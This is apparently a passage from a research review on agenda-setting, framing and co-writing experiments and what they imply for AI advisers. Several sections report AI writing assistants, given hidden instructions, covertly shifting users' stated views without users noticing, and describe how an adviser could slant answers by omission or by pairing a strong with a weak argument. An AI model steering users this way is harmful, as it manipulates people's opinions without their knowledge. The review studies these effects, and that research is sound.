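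In 2009, the political scientist Gabriel Lenz offered another explanation of such results. During the 2000 election, for example, George W. Bush and Al Gore argued over a proposal to invest part of Social Security, the American state pension, in the stock market. As the campaign went on, voters' views of the proposal came to match their choice of candidate more closely. Priming would mean that people already had a view of the proposal and began to give it more weight when choosing a candidate. Lenz suggested that many people had instead learned their preferred candidate's position and adopted it.

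Both accounts predict the same rise in correlation, but researchers can distinguish them by interviewing the same people before and after the campaign. If priming causes the rise, the views people held before the campaign should become better predictors of whom they support. If people adopt their candidate's position, their earlier views should predict no better than before, because the views themselves have changed. Lenz reanalysed four well-known cases this way and found little evidence of priming. Most of the change came from people who had recently learned the parties' positions.

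Defenders of priming can reply that Lenz's cases concern policies, on which people can adopt a party's position, whereas Iyengar and colleagues asked how well a president had done a job and assigned the news at random. That distinction is fair, and Lenz's later book, *Follow the Leader?* (2012), found that voters respond more to politicians' performance than to their policies. But it doesn't rule out another explanation for the table above. Viewers who disliked Carter could have rated his record on defence lower once the news gave them a reason to, which would raise the correlation without any change in weights.

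Lenz's finding limits how far an AI adviser could steer opinion by repeatedly raising an issue. If talking about an issue mainly leads people to adopt their own party's position on it, the adviser would push Democrats one way and Republicans the other, and its developer would not control the direction. This limit does not apply where parties have no known position, as on most of the questions that officials and managers face at work.

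### Experiments outside the laboratory

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran a randomised experiment with working American news outlets, whereas the Yale viewers had watched television in converted offices. Over several years they persuaded 48 mostly small outlets to help, 33 of them in the main experiment. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed to write articles on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and picked one at random for publication. Because the week was chosen at random, public interest in the subject could not have caused the articles to appear then.

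They repeated this 35 times and counted Twitter posts. On the day after publication, posts about the broad policy area rose by 19.4%. Over the whole week, Americans wrote about 13,000 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume or 10.4% of a normal week's. The increase was similar among Democrats and Republicans and had disappeared by the sixth day. More people also posted, so the effect did not come only from enthusiasts posting more often.

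This is strong evidence that a few small outlets can start a national discussion. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved by 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles conveyed, which goes slightly beyond agenda-setting. King, Schneer and White don't claim that the articles changed anyone's mind. People who already agreed may simply have spoken up, and a politician reading the posts would find it hard to tell the difference.

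King later took part in an experiment that pointed to much weaker media influence. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a German news site that reaches about 45% of the country's adult internet users each month. Readers who agreed to take part saw a copy of the homepage with either a true or a false top story. One version reported that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and the other that it had risen. As soon as readers clicked or scrolled, the researchers replaced the page with three questions.

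Of the readers who saw the true story, 68.5% said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. Yet the two groups felt equally safe walking in their neighbourhoods after dark and were equally willing to let the police use facial recognition in public places. The same pattern appeared in experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, with about 15,000 readers in all.

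These results need not conflict with the persuasion experiments, in which facts produced much of the effect. Costello and colleagues presented facts about the same belief they then measured. Anand and colleagues also measured beliefs that their facts directly addressed, and found a large effect. The facts had no visible influence on questions one step removed, such as whether a fall in crime makes facial recognition less necessary. Readers also saw only one short item, often for a few seconds. The study supports the skeptics on attitudes, but it is not evidence about agenda-setting, because Anand and colleagues did not ask which issues readers thought important.

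The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla measured several of these outcomes together. Kalla also co-authored the eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion by chatbots, the skeptics' leading study. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla describe using data from internet-connected televisions to find regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. They then offered a randomly chosen group $15 an hour to watch CNN, a rival channel with a different slant, for four weeks in September 2020. Viewers had to pass quizzes on what CNN had shown to get the money. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 people received the offer and 459 were in the control group. The paid group watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week, a little over 20 hours in total.

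CNN gave far more time to the pandemic and election security, while Fox gave more to race and protests. Three days after the payments ended, the CNN group was much less likely than the control group to see the issues Fox emphasised as important. They were also less likely to believe that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against Covid at its rallies, and *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that they were more supportive of voting by mail. Their views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed. They rated Trump 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm, but Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted.

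One would expect results like these if news mainly affects which issues and facts people have in mind. A researcher who had looked only at votes would have reported minimal effects. But the experiment cannot isolate agenda-setting, because CNN and Fox differ in facts, tone and framing as well as in the subjects they cover. Broockman and Kalla, quoted in Mediaite's *What Happens To Fox News Viewers When They Are Paid*, distinguish agenda-setting and framing from what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports the facts that help its side and leaves out those that don't. They accuse both channels of this. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Kalla told CNN that Fox had covered a set of diplomatic agreements between Israel and Arab states about fifteen times as much as CNN had.

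Filtering is probably the closest parallel in the news literature to an adviser leaving an option off a list. The viewers seem to have noticed it, at least once they could compare Fox with another network. After a month of watching CNN, they were more likely to doubt that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad, by 0.20 standard deviations, although they did not like CNN any better than before.

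Two months later, most of the group had gone back to Fox and their opinions had reverted. Lempinen quotes Obama treating the study as a hopeful sign that views can change, but it is equally good evidence that they change back. Broockman and Kalla interpret the results to mean that a favourite channel continually renews its viewers' beliefs, so its influence may be large while people watch and disappear soon after they stop. If AI advisers that people consult regularly work the same way, an experiment that measured their influence a few months after the last conversation would find none.

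### When audiences choose

In 2008 Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar, who had run the experiments with altered newscasts, predicted a new era of minimal media effects. When three networks all broadcast the news at the same hour, many people with little interest in politics watched it because nothing else was on. With hundreds of channels and websites, those people can avoid the news and partisans can choose outlets that agree with them, so the news reaches fewer people whose views it could change. Older experiments are also a poor guide to this environment, because a researcher who assigns the news removes the choice that now most limits its influence.

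The Fox experiment partly supports them. Viewers were open to what they saw on CNN, but they watched it only while they were paid to. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* similarly reports that people avoid unfamiliar news outlets, but that those who read them are influenced about as much as by established outlets. In both cases the obstacle is reception, as it was for campaign chatbots.

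Lance Holbert, Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason answered Bennett and Iyengar in 2010. They objected that strengthening an existing view is itself an effect, and that people who look for news they agree with don't go out of their way to avoid the other side. They also pointed out that people who seek information are motivated to think about it, and that opinions formed by thinking tend to last. On their account, a medium that lets users choose what to ask for might have more influence on those users, even if it reaches fewer people.

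More recent data on viewing habits also suggest that partisan channels reach people who don't already agree with them. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that people often start watching a partisan channel for reasons unrelated to politics and then form a habit. According to PoliSciData's summary of the study, about one in seven Americans watch more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and over half of that audience are weak partisans, independents or supporters of the other party. In Türkiye, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, exposed people to online news from the other political side for seven months. Participants read more of it, and some became more moderate.

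Bennett and Iyengar's argument doesn't fit AI advisers well. Most people use an assistant for things like recipes, spreadsheets and letters, and don't choose it for its politics. Questions with a political side come up only now and then. In this respect, users are more like the captive audience of the three networks than like Fox viewers. If openly partisan assistants became popular, people might choose the ones that share their politics, and Bennett and Iyengar's prediction would then apply.

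### How far the comparison goes

The clearest difference between an AI adviser and a newscast is that the adviser's user picks the topic. Iyengar and colleagues made people care about pollution by showing them stories they had not asked for. An AI adviser can seldom do this, because an official who asks about congestion, for example, already regards it as a problem. The best-established finding in the field, that coverage makes people consider national issues more important, therefore applies little to AI advisers as people mostly use them now. It would apply more to an assistant that composed a daily news briefing or suggested questions to ask.

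Within the topic, the adviser has more control than an editor. It decides which remedies to list and which side effects to mention, often for someone who will read nothing else on the subject that day. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how agenda-setting research expanded from asking which issues stand out to asking which attributes of an issue or a candidate stand out, a shift that brings it closer to the study of framing. This work on attributes is a better model for the traffic question, but it has weaker experimental support. The randomised experiments on defence, pollution and national policy areas tested the prominence of whole issues, so their results may not carry over to a list of options.

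Chatbots also lack a shared front page. Everyone who bought the same newspaper in 1968 saw the same lead story and knew that others had seen it. The extra posts in King, Schneer and White's experiment came partly from people reading what others had posted. A chatbot's answers are private, and two users may get different ones. Even when many users of one model get the same default, they don't see each other getting it. The answers are therefore less likely to start a public argument or to make a politician feel that the country is demanding action.

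Privacy also makes omissions harder to catch. McCombs and Shaw could count stories because anyone can read a newspaper, and a rival paper can profit by printing what another leaves out. To count what an assistant mentions, researchers need conversation logs or must ask it the same question many times. Users, unlike television viewers, can ask what is missing. An official who types "what other options are there?" may well be told about the congestion charge. But a user is unlikely to ask without some suspicion that something was left out, and none of the participants in New Haven suspected anything.

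News editors rarely intend the effects that these studies found. Iyengar and colleagues attribute the choice of stories mainly to newsroom routine, internal rivalry and commercial pressure, but they still considered its political consequences enormous. An AI assistant's accidental defaults could also have such consequences.

How much an omission matters also depends on what else people hear. The Fox viewers could have learned about the pandemic from a neighbour or a local newspaper, and some presumably did, yet watching different television for a month still changed what they believed about it. The council members who receive the official's memo have their own ideas about traffic, and one may know about congestion charges from a recent trip to Stockholm. None of the news experiments measured how often someone else supplies what the news left out.

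## Framing experiments and their limits

Framing researchers have found that changing the wording or emphasis of a story can move opinions by a fair amount, but that the effect shrinks when people also hear a rival version. The news experiments did not test the effect of a rival version. How far the framing findings apply to AI advisers depends on whether users ever hear one.

Druckman (2001) distinguishes equivalency framing, which puts the same facts in different words, from emphasis framing, which draws attention to different considerations. An AI adviser describing a proposed charge on drivers uses equivalency framing if it writes "80% of drivers would pay nothing" instead of "20% of drivers would have to pay". It uses emphasis framing if it discusses household budgets and says little about clean air.

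### The same facts in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die. Under the gamble, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

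Most people preferred certainty when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each extra life matters a little less than the one before. To see how that produces the reversal, suppose that saving x lives is worth √x and losing x lives is worth −√x:

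| Wording | Chose certainty | Chose the gamble | Value of certainty | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% | √200 = 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% | −√400 = −20.0 | ⅔ × −√600 = −16.3 |

The square root is only an illustration, and the full theory also accounts for how people misjudge probabilities. In the weighted-sum model, the wording changes a value because it makes the same outcome look better or worse, although the reader has learned nothing new.

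Tversky and Kahneman got a similar result by splitting one decision into two. They asked people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which has the same odds but leaves people $10 better off whether they win or lose. When another group saw each pair combined into a single option, all 86 people chose the better one. An adviser that takes a manager through a budget one line at a time could lead to the same kind of mistake, even if it describes every line accurately.

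Later work suggests that the disease result was larger than typical. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found an effect about half as big. *Una revisión meta-analítica del efecto del marco*, which pools 51 studies with about 13,500 participants, found an average effect on risky choices of 0.44 standard deviations. The average was 0.26 when the wording described a single feature, such as calling meat 75% lean or 25% fat. Messages that stressed the benefits of acting differed in effect by 0.44 from messages that stressed the downsides of not acting.

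Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from framing effects. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those shown survival rates and 44% of those shown death rates, and doctors were about as easily swayed as patients. Well-informed viewers of the altered newscasts resisted by arguing back, but people shown a survival rate have no claim to argue with.

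Some sensitivity to framing may be sensible. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed in 2003 that people are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full. Wording therefore carries information, and a patient whose doctor quotes the death rate may be right to take it as a hint. The same inference is riskier with an AI adviser, which may use a phrase only because it is common in its training text.

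### Which considerations count

In political arguments, the two sides usually emphasize and omit different facts rather than describe the same fact differently. Supporters of a congestion charge, for example, talk about air quality, while opponents talk about the cost. The most widely used definition of this emphasis framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who in 1993 described it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent to promote a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do. He added that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

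The experiment researchers cite most often for this kind of framing is in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997). Each participant watched one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white-supremacist group. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which participants read the news on a simulated electronic service.

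The public order story could have had this effect in several ways. It might have brought public order to mind, which is roughly how priming works. It might have given viewers a new belief, for example that a riot was likely. Or viewers might have kept the same beliefs but decided that public order mattered more in this case.

Nelson and colleagues tested the explanation based on what comes to mind by measuring how accessible the two concepts were, which psychologists usually do by timing how quickly people respond to related words. The story people had seen did not affect accessibility, but it did change how important they thought public order was, which is a weight in the weighted-sum model. That change seemed to account for the change in tolerance.

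This is reasonable evidence, but people can also rate a value as important to justify an opinion they have already formed. Someone who has just decided that the Klan should stay away has a reason to say that public order matters a lot. The experiment also doesn't rule out that viewers formed new beliefs, since a story about public order will probably emphasize the danger of violence, which some viewers may not have considered.

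To test whether framing works by adding facts or by changing emphasis, researchers have compared people who know different amounts about an issue. A new fact should have the most effect on people who hadn't heard it, while a change of emphasis should work at least as well on people who already know the arguments, because they have something to reweigh. But Dennis Chong and James Druckman's 2007 review of the field reported that less informed people moved more in some studies and better informed people moved more in others. Framing probably works in both ways, in proportions that depend on how familiar the issue is.

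### How large the effects are and how long they last

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found that, on average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. A medium effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation, which would be slightly larger than the effect of the single overt conversation in the eight-week chatbot experiment (0.36).

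That comparison probably overstates the effect of framing relative to persuasion. Persuasion experiments usually compare a message with no message, whereas many framing experiments, including the one with the two Klan stories, compare two frames that push people in opposite directions. If the frames are equally strong, a gap of half a standard deviation between the groups means each frame moved people by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

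Amsalem and Zoizner also found that framing had a negligible effect on behaviour. This challenges the concern about AI advisers, which is about their effect on decisions. One possible answer is that political behaviour such as voting or donating takes effort, and a mild change of attitude may not be enough to produce it. The city official, by contrast, is going to write the traffic memo anyway, and stressing cost in it takes no more effort than stressing clean air. This mechanism seems plausible to me, but the framing experiments offer little direct evidence for it.

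Framing effects also fade, though studies disagree about how fast. In 2003 Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read an article that presented limits on campaign spending either as a threat to free speech or as a curb on special interests. The effect had disappeared ten days later. In 2011 Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese tested news frames about the European Union and still detected an effect after two weeks. It lasted best among people with moderate political knowledge.

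Chong and Druckman reported in 2010 that when people hear opposing frames some time apart, most go with the one they heard last, because the effect of the earlier one has faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it. Officials who consult an adviser just before they write will often have heard its emphasis last.

### When people hear both sides

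Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault pointed out in 2004 that framing experiments had mostly given each person one frame, whereas in politics people hear competing frames. When they gave some participants both frames, these participants tended to take the side that fitted their own principles. For example, those who cared most about free speech tended to support a rally even after reading about public order.

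In the traffic example, stressing cost turned the official against the charge. If an environmental group then argues just as forcefully for clean air, the official will again weigh the two considerations about equally and mildly favour the charge. The official's beliefs about cost and clean air stay the same throughout, and only the weight given to each changes.

Druckman tested rival wordings in 2004, using problems like the one about the disease. Most of the effect disappeared when people saw both versions of a problem or discussed it in groups whose members had read different versions. The effect survived better in groups whose members had all read the same version. Similarly, in the 2003 experiment on campaign spending, which tested emphasis framing, conversation eliminated the effect only when people had read different articles.

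The fullest test came in 2007, when Chong and Druckman asked people about a plan to limit the growth of a city and about a rally by a hate group. They had other people rate the strength of various arguments, then gave participants different combinations, some balanced and some lopsided. Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. A strong argument beat a weak one even when people read the weak one twice, and a weak argument sometimes moved people further towards the strong argument it was meant to answer.

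Amsalem and Zoizner also found only small effects in the more realistic experiments with competing frames. They conclude that elites can influence citizens by framing issues, but that their ability to do so is limited. Druckman is even more optimistic, arguing that apart from some isolated cases, people use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way.

The results on strong and weak arguments suggest that an AI adviser could give each side of the congestion charge debate one paragraph and still favour one side, by pairing a strong argument with a weak one. Checking for bias by counting arguments would not detect this.

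### Is framing different from persuasion?

Dietram Scheufele argued in 2000 that framing, priming and agenda-setting should be kept separate, and he made the case again with David Tewksbury in 2007. On their account, agenda-setting and priming work by making an issue easier to call to mind, so they depend on how much coverage it gets. Framing works by linking an issue to an idea the audience already has. A story that ties the Klan rally to free speech affects viewers only if they accept that free speech is relevant, but one story may be enough.

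By 2016 Scheufele had become much more critical of the field. In *The End of Framing as We Know It*, Michael Cacciatore, Scheufele and Shanto Iyengar argued that researchers used the word "framing" so broadly that it covered almost any effect of a message. Their main complaint was about emphasis framing. If one group reads about the cost of a policy and another reads about its benefits, the groups have received different information, so a difference in their opinions could be ordinary persuasion. They wanted researchers to return to equivalency framing, where the facts stay the same.

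A researcher could isolate emphasis by giving two groups the same seven facts about congestion charges and varying only the headline and the order of the facts. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus tried to separate emphasis from information in a 2015 working paper, and concluded that information changes opinions more. If this holds generally, a good part of the effect in older experiments came from what people learned.

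If framing works mainly through the facts an adviser mentions or omits, persuasion experiments such as Costello and colleagues' already capture it, which weakens the claim that skeptics of AI persuasion are measuring the wrong channel. Framing experiments are also mostly survey experiments that measure stated attitudes, so it is inconsistent to dismiss persuasion research for using that method and then rely on framing research that uses it too. It is also inconsistent for skeptics to discount laboratory results on persuasion but accept laboratory results on how competing frames cancel each other out.

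Even if framing and persuasion work through the same psychology, defenders of the claim can argue more narrowly that an adviser frames the congestion charge whenever someone asks about traffic, because no answer can give every consideration equal prominence. The effect on each user could still be small.

### Does an AI adviser have a rival?

In the experiments on competition, researchers supplied the opposing frame, which in politics comes from opponents who want to win. When an official asks an AI adviser in private, no opponent sees the answer or can reply. This suggests that the older experiments in which people saw only one frame are the better guide to AI advisers, although critics have long called them unrealistic.

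Discussion with colleagues might not help either, if they have asked the same adviser. In Druckman's experiments, talking did little to remove the framing effect in groups whose members had all read the same version. A council whose members all consulted one model about the charge would resemble those groups. Colleagues who use different assistants, or none, are more likely to supply what one answer left out.

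Framing effects also depend on whether people trust the source. In another 2001 article, *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, Druckman attributed the same frames to Colin Powell, a respected general and later secretary of state, and to Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show, whom people found less credible. The frames affected opinions only when they were attributed to Powell. People who bring a decision to an AI adviser presumably find it credible enough to ask.

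On the skeptical reading, users can ask for the other side, which is easier than finding a rival newspaper, and many answers include arguments on both sides without being asked. In a review of research on framing through language, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) stress that its effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. The official has driven through the town centre, read the local paper and heard shopkeepers complain, and all of these compete with the adviser's emphasis.

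But people may not see a reason to look for another frame. In 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a passage that described crime in a fictional city as either a beast or a virus. Readers of the "beast" version were more likely to propose tougher policing, and hardly any of them mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them. The evidence is shaky, since a team led by Gerard Steen found no effect of the metaphor in similar experiments in 2014. When users do ask for the other side, the same adviser writes the reply. If its argument is weak, Chong and Druckman's results suggest that the user could end up more convinced of the original answer.

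Which reading fits better probably depends on the decision. A congestion charge is controversial, so once the memo reaches the council, motorists and environmental groups will offer rival frames even if the official didn't ask for any. Few people will contest the criteria for choosing a software supplier or the goals of a disaster recovery plan, which officials in Washington State also asked ChatGPT to draft. An adviser's framing is more likely to go unanswered in decisions like these, which framing researchers have seldom studied.

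## Co-writing experiments that shifted users' stated views

In framing experiments, people read a finished text. When a city official writes a traffic memo with an AI adviser, the adviser's suggestions appear while the official is still deciding what to say. Two overlapping teams, publishing in 2023 and 2026, tested whether such suggestions change what people write and the views they state afterwards. Both teams found that they do, and that most people don't notice.

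### A post about social media

In the founding study, Jakesch and colleagues paid 1,506 Americans to reply to a post in a mock Reddit discussion. The post asked whether social media is good for society. The researchers wanted a political subject on which views were mixed but rarely entrenched. Participants had to write at least five sentences, and the task took about six minutes.

The experiment randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media and 491 to write with one that criticised it. Both assistants ran on GPT-3, with hidden instructions on which side to take. About a second and a half after a participant stopped typing, the assistant suggested a continuation of their text, usually a sentence or two. The suggestion appeared letter by letter, as if a co-author were typing it. Participants could accept it one word at a time, ask for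 a different one or ignore it.

Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Participants who wrote alone called social media good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from logistic regression, which compares odds, so "twice as likely" probably means the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%. The effect on the text was about 0.5 standard deviations in each direction.

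Some paid participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 to 1, the posts of people who wrote for less than 160 seconds shifted by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, wrote 25% with the assistant and took only 11.5% entirely from it. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions.

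After the writing task, a survey asked participants whether social media is, overall, good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted answers by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Having an assistant can't by itself explain these shifts, because they went in opposite directions. The two assistant groups ended up about 0.41 standard deviations apart, slightly less than the typical gap between groups who read opposing frames.

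Few participants noticed that the assistant was taking sides. Only 10% of those it agreed with said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those it disagreed with, 30% said this, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Participants were also reluctant to say that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. About 34% of those it agreed with said it had, compared with about 20% of the others.

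Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence. This is fair for what people wrote, where the influence was large, but less clear for their opinions. Judging by the survey, the favourable assistant changed the answers of about 10 in 100 people, on balance, so many participants who denied that it had changed their thinking may have been right.

### More issues, and views recorded in advance

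The 2023 experiment covered one question and used one model. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested five more political issues in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). The paper reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. The team recorded its plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

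In the first experiment, participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing. One group wrote alone, another had an assistant whose suggestions favoured testing, and a third had no assistant but read a fixed list of AI-written arguments for testing. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. People who read the list did not shift as much. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would be normal for such a scale, the difference between the assistant group and the group who wrote alone would be roughly 0.4 standard deviations. That is about twice the effect found in 2023 and similar to the effect of the single overt conversation in the eight-week experiment (0.36).

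According to Cornell University's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers' attitudes, even when they're watching for bias* (2026), the assistant's suggestions in the second experiment leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks before. Participants who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while the control group, by Dolan's account, did not move. The shift occurred across topics and political leanings, according to the release.

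Most participants again thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers therefore expected a warning to help, as warnings do against misinformation. They told some participants about the bias before writing and others immediately afterwards. Neither group's views shifted detectably less than those of participants who were not told.

### Why a warning might fail

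Warnings do seem to work against overt persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that usually argued against their initial view. One experiment was about housing policy, and the other drew on 15 issues such as gun sales and the minimum wage. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 48%. Participants who were also told which side the AI would argue were no better protected. The warning did not noticeably reduce people's trust in AI in general.

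The true reduction may be less than half. When Orchinik and Rand combined their results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the change in ratings by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter. But some of those 8.4 points probably came from the usual drift of extreme ratings towards the middle, which here counted as a move towards the AI's side. A warning couldn't prevent that drift, so it probably removed more than a quarter of the actual persuasion.

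Even a reduction of a quarter contrasts with the result for co-writing. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people resist once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. The results may differ because resisting is easier in a conversation, where the chatbot's argument is separate from the user's own thoughts and a warned user can discount it. A writing assistant's suggestion continues the user's own sentence, and a warned writer might reject the suggestions that look biased, keep the ones that seem right and feel that the problem is dealt with. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and found that writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

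The difference might also come from how the two teams measured attitudes. Orchinik and Rand asked for people's views just before and just after the conversation. A warned participant could remember the first answer and deliberately repeat it, either out of caution or because they took the warning as a sign that the researchers hoped to see resistance. Participants in the co-writing experiment had given their first answers weeks earlier, so they would have found this much harder. If so, warnings protect people less in everyday life than Orchinik and Rand's result suggests, because few people record their opinions before they consult a chatbot.

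The co-writing experiment was also smaller, with 1,097 participants split between a control group, a group that used the assistant without a warning and two groups that learned of its bias. The researchers could easily have missed a warning effect that removed a fifth of the shift. They would have been less likely to miss a reduction of half, since they could compare each person's answer with an earlier one. Giving the same warning to people who chat and people who co-write, and measuring their views in the same way, would help to separate these explanations.

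Telling people about an AI's values can change how they use it. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, studied 149 people in India and the United States. Before writing with the AI, some participants saw a chart of its supposed values, which the researchers had made by putting 15 questions from an international values survey to GPT-4o. Seeing the chart reduced the share of the final essay that came from the AI by 20% on average. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral towards the values in the chart, so participants seem to have reacted to the idea that an AI has values rather than to a slant they noticed in its text.

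Gao and colleagues measured text, not attitudes, and using less of an assistant's text may not protect a person's opinions. Dolan reports that in the experiment on standardised testing, even the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions moved towards the assistant's position. Singling out these participants is risky, because they chose to accept nothing and may differ from the rest in other ways. But in 2023 people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them, so those who refused everything were probably more opposed to testing than average. That would tend to hide a shift towards favouring testing rather than create one.

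### How writing with an assistant could change a view

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contain arguments the writer had not considered. A participant who thinks social media causes anxiety might read a suggestion that it helps isolated people find company, and then view it more favorably. This would be ordinary persuasion by information.

Information probably explains part of the effect. An earlier version of the 2026 paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes only that the added information does not fully explain the influence, because the fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant. The comparison is imperfect because people can skim a list, whereas a suggestion appears at the cursor when they are looking for something to say and fits what they have just written. They may have paid more attention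 to the suggestions for these reasons alone.

Jakesch and colleagues offer another argument against the information account. Participants' posts differed from the control group's by a similar amount throughout, starting with the first sentence. If the assistant's arguments had gradually convinced people, their posts should have moved further towards its side as they wrote. This is weak evidence about opinions, because the posts contain some of the assistant's own words. An assistant that supplied part of every sentence would produce a constant difference in the text even if its arguments were slowly changing the writer's mind.

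Participants may also have deferred to a tool that seemed expert. When the assistant agreed with them, 84% said it was knowledgeable and had expertise, and when it disagreed, only 15% said it lacked these qualities. Druckman's experiment with Colin Powell and Jerry Springer showed that a credible source can make a frame effective. But Jakesch and colleagues presented the assistant as a support tool without a personality, and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it. Warnings that the assistant was biased also failed to reduce the effect, as they should have if people adopted its view because they trusted it, unless they thought it could be both biased and well informed.

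Williams-Ceci and colleagues favour the explanation that the assistant leads people to write something more one-sided than they otherwise would, and that their opinions then shift to match what they wrote. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen. In cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, and ease the discomfort by coming to believe it. In self-perception, a theory Daryl Bem set out in 1972, people with no firm opinion infer what they think from what they have said, much as an observer would. In biased scanning, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and people still have them in mind when they answer the survey.

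People's opinions do shift towards what they write, even without an AI. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some wrote arguments for a policy that students generally opposed, in most places a rise in their own tuition fees. Others wrote about a neutral subject. Those who had argued for the policy ended up more favourable to it, by an amount similar to the effect of co-writing:

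| What people did | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wrote with an assistant that criticised social media | 0.19 |
| Wrote with an assistant that favoured social media | 0.22 |
| Wrote arguments for an unpopular policy, without AI | 0.26 |
| Had one overtly persuasive conversation with a chatbot | 0.36 |

The similarity is suggestive, but the tasks were very different. Vaidis and colleagues told students which side to argue, while Jakesch and colleagues asked people for their own opinion, and only the assistant nudged them toward a side.

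The same experiment casts doubt on two of the psychological accounts, dissonance and self-perception. Both predict that students who were told they could refuse would move further than students who were simply instructed to write, because words written under orders reveal little about what a person believes and give them little reason to feel inconsistent. But the two groups moved equally. Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* quotes Sleegers as still finding some support for dissonance theory, because writing the essay did change attitudes. Felt freedom may also matter more than the instructions people receive. People who write against their own view seem to adopt the position they argued for only if they report having felt free to refuse, although those people may have been less opposed to it in the first place.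 Writers who use an AI assistant nearly always feel free to refuse its suggestions.

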